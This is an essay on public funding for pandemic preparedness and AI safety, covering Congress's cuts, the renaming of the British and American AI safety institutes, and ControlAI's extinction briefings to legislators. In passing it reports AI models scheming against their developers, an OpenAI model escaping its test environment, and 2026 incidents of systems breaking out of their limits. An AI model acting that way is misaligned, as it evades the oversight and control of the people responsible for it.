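Other governments have also paid much less than advocates wanted. The World Bank's Pandemic Fund gives grants to poorer countries for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers. While Congress was discussing the idea, Carolyn Reynolds of the Pandemic Action Network, an advocacy group, called for a $10 billion global fund, with at least $2 billion a year from the United States. Devex's *What's in the US Senate's pandemic preparedness bill?* reported her proposal and warned that such sums might be hard to get from a tight foreign aid budget. When the fund opened in November 2022, donors had pledged about $1.4 billion in total, roughly a seventh of the $10 billion Reynolds wanted.

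The White House had first asked for $600 million in Build Back Better, but Democrats dropped all of it while keeping $1.3 billion for vaccine production and related work. The Pandemic Action Network criticised this decision in *Exclusion of Pandemic Financing in the Build Back Better Act*. The White House then included $4.5 billion for the fund in the $88.2 billion request. Its main reason was that "a biological threat anywhere can turn into a health emergency everywhere". It also hoped that American money would attract other donors and that the fund would make it easier to measure gaps in each country's defences.

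The co-benefit case for the fund is weak, at least for donors. A new laboratory in a poorer country helps patients there every day, but an American or European voter benefits only in the rare event that it stops an outbreak from spreading. Each donor can also hope that another will pay. This may explain why Democrats cut the fund completely but the domestic programmes only partly.

American party politics can't be the whole reason that governments underfund preparedness. Most of the donors had no dispute with the CDC and no Republican senators to persuade, and they still gave far less than the target.

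### Why Congress paid for so little

In August 2021, while the Delta variant was spreading, Democrats were considering cutting $25 billion from the $30 billion proposal, according to Common Dreams' *'Stunning': Democrats Considering Major Cuts to Future Pandemic Preparedness* (2021). Gabe Bankman-Fried said that having to fight for the money so soon after COVID-19 "defies belief". The Institute for Progress thought in March 2022 that public support was probably at its peak and would fall as COVID-19 faded from voters' minds, but the timing of the proposed cuts suggests that fading memory was not the main problem.

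Fading memory of the pandemic may explain why advocates never got another chance as good as 2021, but it can't explain why they failed that year. It fits some later events better, since the requests shrank and Congress took back unspent COVID-19 money. Even so, BARDA's annual budget rose in both 2024 and 2026, as the pandemic grew more distant.

Partisan conflict, by contrast, explains little about 2021, because Democrats controlled Congress and were writing a bill they meant to pass alone. Republicans mattered indirectly, because each party held 50 Senate seats and, without Republican support, any Democratic senator could demand cuts. But Democrats decided to cut preparedness by a larger share than most other things in the bill.

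The parties' disagreement matters much more from 2022. Republicans refused more COVID-19 money, arguing that Congress had already provided billions. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, blamed the CDC's bad advice for deaths, economic damage and lost education in *Omnibus Bill Throws More Money at CDC, Does Not Reform It*, and objected to rewarding the agency with a larger budget. Senators from both parties could agree on reform, as the 20–2 vote shows, but Murray's separate bill to spend $4.5 billion a year on public health infrastructure had only Democratic cosponsors.

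Murray's bill would have paid for the ordinary public health work that co-benefits are supposed to make attractive, yet it had less Republican support than a law about pandemics, which should worry advocates of co-benefit framing. After COVID-19, many Republicans may have seen strengthening public health agencies as strengthening the people who had closed schools. *The Case for a Pandemic Moonshot*, in The New Atlantis, acknowledged that trust in public health had suffered badly, and argued that the Apollo Program's technologies could have prevented much of the harm with less disruption to daily life. That co-benefit was aimed at people who hated the restrictions, but there is no sign that it changed any votes.

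Budget limits explain a large part of the 2021 cut to preparedness funding. If Democrats had cut preparedness in proportion to the whole bill, it would have kept $7.9 billion. It kept $3 billion, so roughly $5 billion of the $12.8 billion cut came from its low priority and the rest from the smaller total. Democrats still allocated $550 billion to climate change, as Fox News reported in *Biden's Build Back Better plan calls for 185 times more spending*. Fox was attacking the plan, but its figure for preparedness matches KFF's.

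Annual spending limits also matter, because the extra money the health agencies want for 2027 to 2029 averages about $11 billion a year, more than 5% of the Senate's basic funding for health, education and labour. According to Devex, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposed exempting health security from spending caps, as Congress had done for overseas wars.

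But a spending limit doesn't determine which programs get funded within it. The Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* notes that the 2026 law funded more than a thousand local projects that senators had requested. Voting for BARDA funding would have given most of those senators nothing to announce in their home states.

Weak framing, the remaining explanation, also seems unlikely. A better pitch might have changed the result if legislators had failed to see why pandemics mattered, but the 20–2 vote suggests that most of them already thought the problem deserved action. Advocates had also tried nearly every argument short of extinction, including health, jobs, security, economic returns and the danger of something worse than COVID-19.

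Some evidence suggests that ordinary benefits helped particular programmes. Democrats protected general public health money better than preparedness money in Build Back Better, and more than half of what they kept was for clinics, medical training and staff. These have obvious uses in a normal year, and hospitals, universities and health workers had good reasons to lobby for them. The 2023 increases for infrastructure and data follow the same pattern.

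BioShield doesn't fit this pattern. Stockpiled smallpox drugs help almost no one in a normal winter, but Congress has kept paying for them and added $25 million in 2026. BioShield's suppliers benefit from the funding, and members can support it on security grounds even if they dislike the CDC. BioShield was also an existing program, which gave it an important advantage over the proposed Apollo Program.

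Congress usually renewed existing programmes with small changes and refused large new ones, whether advocates stressed benefits to hospitals or the risk of catastrophe. This may be the best single description of the period, and it fits the trade-offs appropriators have to make. But it is only a partial explanation, because Democrats were willing to start very large climate programmes in the same years.

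So biosecurity's low priority in a shrinking bill probably did the most damage in 2021, and partisan conflict made recovery difficult from 2022. Later requests became easier to ignore as memories of the pandemic faded. Better framing might have saved a few billion dollars in Build Back Better, but it is very unlikely to have won $65 billion.

It is unknown whether an extinction argument would have done better, because nobody asked Congress for the same money at the same time on the ground that a pandemic could wipe out humanity. Co-benefit framing was insufficient even in very favourable conditions, but Congress might have granted even less without it. The requests also mixed everyday benefits with warnings of catastrophe, so it is impossible to tell how much either contributed.

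Most of the requests were also for billions of dollars a year, far more than most advocates ask for. In 2023 Congress added $150 million to public health infrastructure and $75 million to data systems, even as it turned down the $88.2 billion request. Grimm's proposal for up to $100 million a year is similar in size to those increases, so the failure of the larger plans is weak evidence that his would fail.

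## AI safety funded as security and competitiveness

Advocates of AI safety research had no disaster like COVID-19 to point to, but the British and American governments began paying for it in 2023. Ministers and officials mostly justified the money with economic growth or national security, and seldom with the risk of human extinction. In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. That makes it possible to check roughly whether a new label brings in money and whether it changes how the money is spent.

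### A growth fund becomes a safety institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, that learn from huge collections of text or images and can do many different tasks. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* made a mainly economic case for the money. Ministers cited research suggesting that wide use of these models could triple Britain's productivity growth rate. They planned to spend the money on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, and expected the first pilots within six months. Safety was part of the economic case because people and businesses would only adopt AI they trusted.

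Seven months later the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, with a very different purpose. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) explained in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The institute would study four things:

- whether AI could help people commit crimes, attack computer systems or build weapons
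- harm to society, such as biased outputs, manipulation and damage to democracy
- how easily someone could get around a system's safeguards
- loss of control, including whether a system could deceive its operators, copy itself or resist attempts to intervene

DSIT noted that some experts feared humanity could lose control of advanced AI, with "potentially catastrophic and permanent consequences". This warning is close to an extinction argument, but it appeared in a paper about an institute that already had funding.

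The institute took over the taskforce's researchers and safety work. The taskforce's other jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British capability, stayed with DSIT. DSIT still cited the whole £100 million when it claimed that Britain was spending more on AI safety than any other country, and it didn't say how much of the money had gone to safety.

Ministers announced a fund mostly to spread AI through the economy, and within a year part of it was paying for research on loss of control. An advocate could fairly call this a success for the economic pitch, but it could have happened without anyone planning it. Ministers may have become more worried about AI during 2023, and the taskforce was the obvious place to put the work.

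DSIT also promised to repeat the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, if the institute could show that it still needed the money.

### Britain drops "safety"

Labour won the general election in July 2024 and at first kept the institute's name. In October, the technology minister Feryal Clark told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that the government intended to put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing. In early 2025, a minister repeated the promise in the UK government's *FST letter on AI governance* and said the government was committed to "supporting and growing" the institute.

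Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, at a security conference in Munich. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* argued for the institute on both security and economic grounds. It said the institute would protect the public from weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would increase public confidence in AI, which would speed up adoption and "put more money in people's pockets".

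The meaning of "security" had changed. In the 2023 paper, DSIT defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attack, theft and tampering, and put both safety and security within the institute's remit. Kyle later used the word to mean protecting the country from what people might do with AI.

Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", but the same announcement added a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, whose subjects would include AI-generated images of child abuse. It also ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech, although biased outputs had been on the institute's original list. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that other programmes in the department were dealing with bias.

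The letter also kept the most speculative part of the original list, which the press release left out. Kyle wrote that danger might come "from the models themselves", as well as from people who misuse them, and that the government must not ignore this.

The table shows how the purpose and the money changed.

| Date | Body | Main stated purpose | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce | Growth, British capability and adoption of AI | £100 million to start |
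| November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | Avoiding surprise from advanced AI | The taskforce's 2024–25 funding, repeated yearly to 2030 |
| April 2025 | AI Security Institute | National security and crime | £66 million for 2025–26 |
| October 2025 | AI Security Institute | Maintaining current operations | £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30 |
| October 2026 | AI Security Institute | Security, investor confidence and adoption | £120 million extra, with no period stated |

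£60 million is about $80 million at late 2026 exchange rates. Under Shulman and Thornley's package, the United States would spend up to $1 billion a year on AI safety and governance.

### The American institute

The Biden administration announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the institute in fiscal 2024. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes the institute's job as understanding and defining the risks of AI and offering guidance on reducing them.

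In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the centre would keep much of the institute's work: testing AI systems, writing guidance and making voluntary agreements with developers. It would also take on new work, such as assessing rival countries' AI, tracking international competition and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The statement did not include a budget.

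Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", which shows that security arguments are also open to attack. An advocate who leaves extinction out of a pitch risks roughly the same suspicion Lutnick had of earlier officials, that they were using security as a cover for something else. But Lutnick still gave the centre national security work, much of it aimed at foreign competitors.

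Outside observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the centre as keeping the same core mission under a new name, and credited support from both parties. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a shift from reducing long-term risk to speed and global competitiveness. The centre's list of tasks supports both readings. The change would have been much more noticeable to a foreign regulator than to a company that had agreed to let the old institute test its models.

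### Research grants and the promise of growth

Governments have also paid outside researchers. In 2023 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, announced $20 million for AI safety research, part of it from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. The agency already had a budget for computer science, so advocates didn't have to win a separate vote in Congress. This route is much easier than the one the pandemic campaigners took, but it only works for sums that fit within an agency's existing budget.

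The Conservative government announced Britain's first scheme, £8.5 million of grants, at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The grants were for research on what it called systemic safety, or how to prepare society for widespread AI. In the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*, the institute's research director, Christopher Summerfield, said the country had to adapt its infrastructure to a world in which AI is part of everything people do. The institute expected to spend the first £4 million on about 20 projects, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*.

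The renamed institute then launched a £5 million Challenge Fund, which offered up to £200,000 per project. The government promoted it largely on economic grounds. DIGIT, a Scottish technology news site, reported that the government hoped research on AI's risks would increase public trust and "remove barriers" for organisations that wanted to adopt AI. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* quotes Clark as saying that AI was driving growth and creating jobs.

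The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, described the same fund differently. In SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*, he said it would support work on resisting misuse, "ensuring human oversight over autonomous systems" and strengthening society against new threats. The minister talked about jobs, but at least in this case, that co-benefit framing didn't stop the fund from also covering the more catastrophic risk that people lose control of AI.

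The economic argument is rather weak. It works only if research makes AI safer, people notice, their trust rises, and they then use AI more productively than they otherwise would. The government gave no estimate for any of these steps. Paying for training might be a better way to speed up adoption, and a finance minister who only wanted to raise trust might be tempted to fund reassuring research. Treasury officials probably had little reason to check the argument, because only £5 million was at stake.

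### Whether the new label protected the money

If "security" was meant to protect the British institute's budget, it didn't work very well in the first year. DSIT allocated £66 million for 2025–26, two months after the renaming. That October, DSIT (2025) published plans that set the budget at £60 million for each of the next four years, a cut of 9% before inflation. If prices rise by 2% a year, the institute will be able to buy about 16% less in 2029–30 than in 2025–26.

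Funding for the rest of the department's research did better. DSIT expected its total research budget to grow faster than inflation, and planned to give UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British science, 13% more in cash terms by 2029–30. It would be hard to show from these figures that AI security was a rising priority.

The Conservatives had promised the institute yearly funding until 2030 when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, and Labour had promised to support and expand it under that name. The planned budgets look more like a slightly disappointing version of those promises than a reward for the new name, though the institute might have lost more under the old one.

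The government had named the institute for security but funded it, at least on paper, as part of a plan for economic growth. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the £240 million for those four years was part (12%) of a £2 billion settlement for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for getting economic benefits from AI.

The extra £120 million announced in October 2026 is better evidence that the security label helped attract funding. If it covers the same four years, it raises the institute's budget by half. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) listed the money under "AI Security", alongside measures against cyber-attacks and biological threats, and argued that security would give investors confidence and help AI spread through the economy. The name "AI Security Institute" may have fitted this package better than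 "AI Safety Institute" would have.

But the institute had had its new name for 20 months by then, and its planned budget had fallen during that time, so something else must have changed. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in Hürriyet Daily News, points to security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing, which had put governments under pressure to act. Campaigners had also been briefing legislators about extinction. The incidents seem the more likely cause because the money followed them so closely, though the security label may have helped ministers decide where to send it.

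The American record can't settle whether framing AI safety as security and competitiveness wins government funding, because Lutnick announced new tasks but no new money, and the institute's $10 million was small enough that Congress could have kept, doubled or removed it without much affecting any other programme.

### A change of government

The change of administration is a good explanation for the American renaming. Lutnick was replacing a Biden-era office with a "pro-innovation" one, and he openly criticised earlier officials' conduct. Another commerce secretary from the same party might have chosen a different name, but would probably still have wanted one that marked a break with Biden.

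It explains the British renaming less well. Labour ministers ran the AI Safety Institute for seven months before they renamed it, and in October 2024 they were still planning to write it into law and to regulate the companies that build the most powerful models. Kyle announced the new name a few weeks after Labour published its AI Opportunities Action Plan and less than four weeks after Trump took office. Either event could have made "safety" less attractive to a government that wanted growth and good relations with Washington.

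Kyle gave a different reason, saying the new name matched what the public expected of such a body. That may be true in Britain, but in the AI Policy Institute's American poll, voters preferred general safety testing to national-security testing.

The promised legal footing might have protected the institute better than a change of name, because a minister can close part of a department much more easily than a body that Parliament has created. In June 2025 the institute was still a directorate within DSIT. A law wouldn't have guaranteed its budget either, but a hostile minister would have had to go back to Parliament to close the institute.

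### What happened to research on loss of control

Critics expected the renamings to change the institutes' work. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) warned that Britain was turning its attention to military and security uses of frontier AI. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, based this warning on the British institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Kyle had said the partnership was for assessing risks. Risk assessment can be hard to separate from military use, since people who learn what a model can do for an attacker also learn what it could do for an army.

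Someone mainly worried about existential catastrophe would care more about loss of control, which the British institute kept working on. Baroness Lloyd, a government whip, included "risks from autonomous systems" among the institute's subjects in *AI Security Institute* (2025), a written answer to the House of Lords. In Narayan's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an MP questioning the AI minister in March 2026 described the institute's research as covering AI's ability to evade human control and models' tendency to take "misaligned actions", meaning ones that conflict with what people intend. In July 2025 the institute also launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI systems do what people want. The fund began with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities, and is about three times the size of the Challenge Fund.

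It is unknown whether loss of control kept its share of the institute's budget, because DSIT's research plans give only one figure for the whole institute. DSIT (2026) reported that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had grown to over 100 technical staff. The institute had also gained a criminal misuse team just before its planned budget fell. Unless the new team cost very little, or the work on bias had cost a lot, some other subject probably got less than it would have otherwise.

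Work on crime competes strongly for that money. Fraud and child abuse images have victims today, police forces want help with them, and a home secretary can announce the results. Research showing that a model might one day resist shutdown offers nothing so concrete. If officials justify a budget by pointing to crime, spending could therefore shift towards work on crime over several years without anyone deciding to stop research on loss of control. The evidence so far doesn't show that this has happened.

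The American change looks more serious. The US Department of Commerce told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and its examples were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, not loss of control. The closest item, a search for backdoors and "covert, malicious behavior", applies to AI from adversary countries, so it would not obviously cover an American model that deceived its own developers.

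The word "demonstrable" is less of an obstacle than it was in 2025, because officials could now reasonably call at least a mild form of loss of control a demonstrated risk. In the Hugging Face incident, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment.

### New money in late 2026

In Britain's October 2026 Budget, the chancellor, John Healey, announced £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to detect and respond to AI systems "operating outside their intended controls", according to *Budget 2026*, a report for the London newspaper City AM (Koopman, 2026). Healey justified the unit by pointing to ordinary events. Businesses and public services are using more AI agents, which carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, and someone has to deal with the ones that go wrong. The unit would be less useful against a system capable enough to hide what it was doing, so the country would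 still depend on research to deal with such systems.

The Budget gave more to defending society than to studying AI systems. Healey's package included £165 million for biosecurity, of which £100 million is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. It also included £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, £60 million for a National Cyber Shield and £24 million for cyber security in places such as hospitals and schools. Together these come to £319 million, about twice the £160 million for the institute and the new unit.

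Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued for this kind of spending in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the technology can do. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this will produce superintelligence. They argue that countries should therefore reform their institutions and become harder to damage, and they call this kind of resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

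Their argument for resilience suits co-benefit framing because a hospital that fixes its software is safer from both ordinary criminals and powerful AI. Better defences would reduce the damage from many attacks, including some by an AI that nobody controlled, but they wouldn't show a developer whether a new model was deceiving its testers. A government that funded only resilience would be relying on its ability to cope with whatever developers built.

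The essay can't have prompted the British funding, because it came out 13 days after the Budget. Ministers had already chosen a similar mix of spending for their own reasons, including growth, cyber-attacks and the recent incidents.

In the United States, the politics has changed faster than the funding. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, October 2026). Putting an intelligence chief in charge presents advanced AI as a security matter even more plainly than renaming the institutes did. A president can create a task force and staff it from existing agencies, but new money needs an appropriation, and no publicly known appropriation has followed.

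Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. According to Transformer, strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Hearings and new rules for companies would not fund research, however. Candidates had mostly campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, and members can keep their promises on those issues without funding a safety institute. The new majorities take over in January 2027, so they have not yet had a chance to vote on its budget.

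## Telling legislators about extinction directly

Advocates who leave extinction out of a pitch usually assume that legislators would dismiss it or be afraid to support it in public. Extinction was the weakest theme in message tests on the public, but a legislator hears a much fuller case in a 45-minute meeting with a policy adviser than a survey respondent gets from one line. ControlAI, a British campaign group, has been telling legislators about extinction since late 2024. It wants governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI so much more capable than humans that we may be unable to control it.

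### How the briefings work

ControlAI began with no contacts in Parliament, so its advisers emailed members, kept writing until they got an answer, and asked the people they met to suggest colleagues. García Martínez describes meetings held up to May 2025 in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. About 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. MPs typically had three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, so few offices had anyone who could research the subject.

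The advisers start with a one-sentence statement from 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They hand over the list of signatories, which includes Nobel laureates and AI scientists, and point out Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. An adviser who instead opens by saying that AI could wipe out humanity has to prove it right away, and García Martínez thought a campaigner had too little authority to do that alone.

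The advisers explain what worries these people only after this. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but AI systems learn from data, and their developers don't fully understand the result. Companies are also making these systems more autonomous. The advisers cite a study in which AI models schemed against their developers' intentions, and they compare AI to bridges, medicines and aircraft, which companies must show to be safe before the public uses them. They keep the argument simple so that a parliamentarian can repeat it to a constituent.

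This order helps because a busy MP can't check a forecast of extinction, or of any other unprecedented disaster, but can easily check who signed a statement. Some parliamentarians object that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investors. The advisers reply that Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and that some employees were willing to give up shares worth millions to do the same. This answers the charge of hype well, but it wouldn't persuade someone who thinks the experts are sincere but wrong.

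The advisers also quote the government. When Peter Kyle announced the AI Security Institute's new name in Munich, he warned that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". ControlAI could therefore present its concern as one a cabinet minister already shared.

### How much the signatures are worth

lgonza and a co-author assessed the campaign in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement, and the group had held more than 160 meetings. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, which means that about 7% of MPs had signed. The other 32 sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. About three staff worked on the British parliamentary campaign.

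ControlAI reports that 48.5% of the politicians it persuaded to meet went on to sign. This figure leaves out politicians who already supported the campaign and those who signed without a meeting. García Martínez reported a rate of one in three a year earlier. The pitch may have improved, or signing may have become easier once a hundred colleagues had done so. Neither figure covers the politicians who ignored the emails, who were probably less open to the argument.

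The assessment isn't independent. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which was founded by some of ControlAI's staff and collaborates with ControlAI. ControlAI commented on a draft, and the authors concluded that donors worried about extinction should give ControlAI more money. They disclosed all of this, and they published figures for other campaigns so readers could check their claim that ControlAI was among the fastest.

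| Campaign | Signatures | Time | Signatures per year | Parliamentary staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | About 3 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate change law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 |

ControlAI gained about 31 signatures a year for each member of its parliamentary staff, which was efficient but comparable to Zero Hour's 22 to 45. The result is more surprising for its subject than for its speed. MPs had known about climate change and the European Union for decades, whereas only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI when ControlAI began. People had also wrongly told the group that politicians would never support such strong wording.

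Signatories to ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* say, correctly, that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority. The wording is milder than it first appears, because signatories don't themselves say that AI could cause extinction. They also say that specialised AI boosts growth, innovation and public services, that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and that Britain can have the benefits of AI if the government keeps its promise to regulate the most powerful systems.

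An MP could sign mainly because of the security risk, or because the government hadn't kept a promise. The line about growth reassures signatories that regulation needn't reduce growth much, but it isn't strictly a co-benefit, since regulation doesn't create the specialised AI. ControlAI has therefore shown that many politicians will sign a text that mentions extinction when it also mentions things they already cared about, but it hasn't tested a statement about extinction alone.

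The statement's signatories are also asking for regulation rather than money, so they don't have to say which hospital or school should get less. A backbencher can support a rule for AI companies without upsetting constituents. An American authorising committee is in a similar position, since it can endorse a programme without funding it.

British backbenchers also have very little power over spending, because only ministers can propose increases. Ministers mostly hear from the AI industry. According to lgonza and a co-author, AI companies and their allies had at least 530 documented meetings with ministers between late 2024 and the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one. ControlAI has briefed the Prime Minister's office, but most of its effort has gone into people who have no power to fund a safety institute.

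Andrea Miotti (2026), ControlAI's founder, argues that preventing superintelligence will take funding, diplomacy and sustained attention, and that countries won't provide these, or stay vigilant when politics changes, unless they really understand the danger. If he is right, funding won by promising better hospital software could disappear as soon as someone offered better software for less money. But fear of a disaster can fade too, as it did in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, and ControlAI's campaign is too new to show whether conviction lasts longer.

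### From signatures to a bill

The campaign produced its first parliamentary results in the House of Lords. In a debate on 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, asked how the government would keep advanced AI controllable, according to the House of Lords Library. He based the question on a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about AI systems that might evade human control. Another passage of the debate records one speaker urging the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence "poses an extinction threat to humanity" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

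Three weeks later Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked about an international moratorium on superintelligence and thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament). The government was noncommittal. In an answer that week, it said that the definition of superintelligence and whether anyone could achieve it were matters of debate (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill, with 11 co-sponsors from three parties and help from ControlAI. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as widespread disruption to infrastructure or severe harm to human life. The minister would also have to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* notes that the amendment's definition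 of superintelligence could be the first in law. The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May.

Sobel went much further on 8 September, when he introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence in Britain. Under the bill, the state would monitor and restrict the steps that lead to superintelligence, offenders could face prison or large fines, and the government would have to seek a global ban. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. The government refused, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Parliament was due to debate the bill next on 13 November, but bills like this rarely become law without the government's help.

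On 19 November Ben Lake, a Welsh nationalist MP who had signed ControlAI's statement, was due to lead the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026), an article in the local paper, reported that Lake praised AI as an engine of growth and then cited a former Anthropic engineer's warning that superintelligence could pose an existential threat within the decade. Lake also said that "we owe it to future generations to act", which is close to the longtermist argument that many advocates avoid.

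American politicians were taking up the subject too. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for offenders, according to OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026). In *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, Pinsent Masons thought the bill had little chance while Republicans controlled Congress. They lose that control in January 2027, but President Trump can still veto bills.

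By late 2026, a politician in either country could talk about extinction without looking like a crank. ControlAI was not solely responsible for this, because AI companies had disclosed several incidents that year in which their systems broke out of their intended limits. No government had adopted the policy ControlAI wanted, and none of the bills or debates was about research funding. The only clear funding increase was an extra £120 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, which ministers justified by citing security and investment.

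ControlAI's allies also change their arguments to suit the audience. In PoliticsHome, Sobel wrote that experts and company heads had repeatedly warned of extinction. In the parts of the Commons speech that Pinsent Masons quotes, Sobel talked about national security and sovereignty and told colleagues "we need to take back control". The bill defines superintelligence by the damage it could do to the security of the United Kingdom. A week after introducing it, Sobel, as chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, called for a broader AI law to protect individuals from harms such as unfair automated decisions, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). Sobel probably believes all of these arguments. The direct approach therefore differs less from co-benefit framing than it seems to, since its supporters also make arguments about security and growth alongside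 their warnings of extinction.

### An American law about catastrophe

Congress has passed one law that deals openly with the worst disasters. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022. Shulman and Thornley saw it as a promising step when it reached the Senate's calendar late that year. That version would have required the President to set up an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk and send Congress a detailed assessment with expert estimates and recommendations.

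The Senate never voted on the bill by itself. Congress put a revised version into the annual defence authorisation act that December, and gave the work to the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency. The law defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, so legislators from both parties voted for a text that mentioned extinction explicitly. But they were voting on a huge defence bill, and probably few of them noticed the definition.

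The law led to an assessment, published in 2024 by the research organisation RAND, that covered asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and AI. The law also required the agencies to plan for catastrophes and test their plans in an exercise, but it appropriated no money to make any of the disasters less likely.

Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act in the same month as Portman and Peters's law, also inside a much larger bill. Its sponsors pointed to mask shortages and late tests, while Portman and Peters warned of global catastrophe. Both laws gave federal agencies new duties and almost no new money. Portman and Peters hadn't asked for much money, so their law doesn't show that Congress would refuse to fund prevention when the argument is about catastrophe. It does suggest that talking frankly about catastrophe doesn't stop Congress from passing a law that costs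 little.

### Whether leaving extinction out is dishonest

If legislators can hear about extinction without throwing the advocate out of the room, it is harder to excuse leaving it out. Critics could accuse advocates who stress co-benefits of hiding their real reasons. Spelled out, the charge would be something like this:

1. The advocate wants the project mainly because it makes extinction less likely.
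2. The advocate gives the legislator only other reasons, such as earlier warning of flu.
3. The legislator concludes that these are the advocate's main reasons.
4. The advocate expects this and does nothing to correct it.
5. The legislator might decide differently if they knew the truth.
6. It is wrong to leave someone with a false belief, for your own purposes, when it might change their decision.

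If all of these are true, the advocate has done something wrong even if every sentence in the pitch was accurate.

Many advocates don't fit the description. Someone who works on disease detection may care a great deal about both ordinary and engineered outbreaks, and may not know which matters more to them. Legislators also probably don't draw the false conclusion, because they meet lobbyists every day and expect them to choose arguments that suit the listener. When a company that makes sequencing machines praises early warning of flu, no senator concludes that flu is its main concern. But a legislator may trust a non-profit more than a company, and take its stated purpose at face value.

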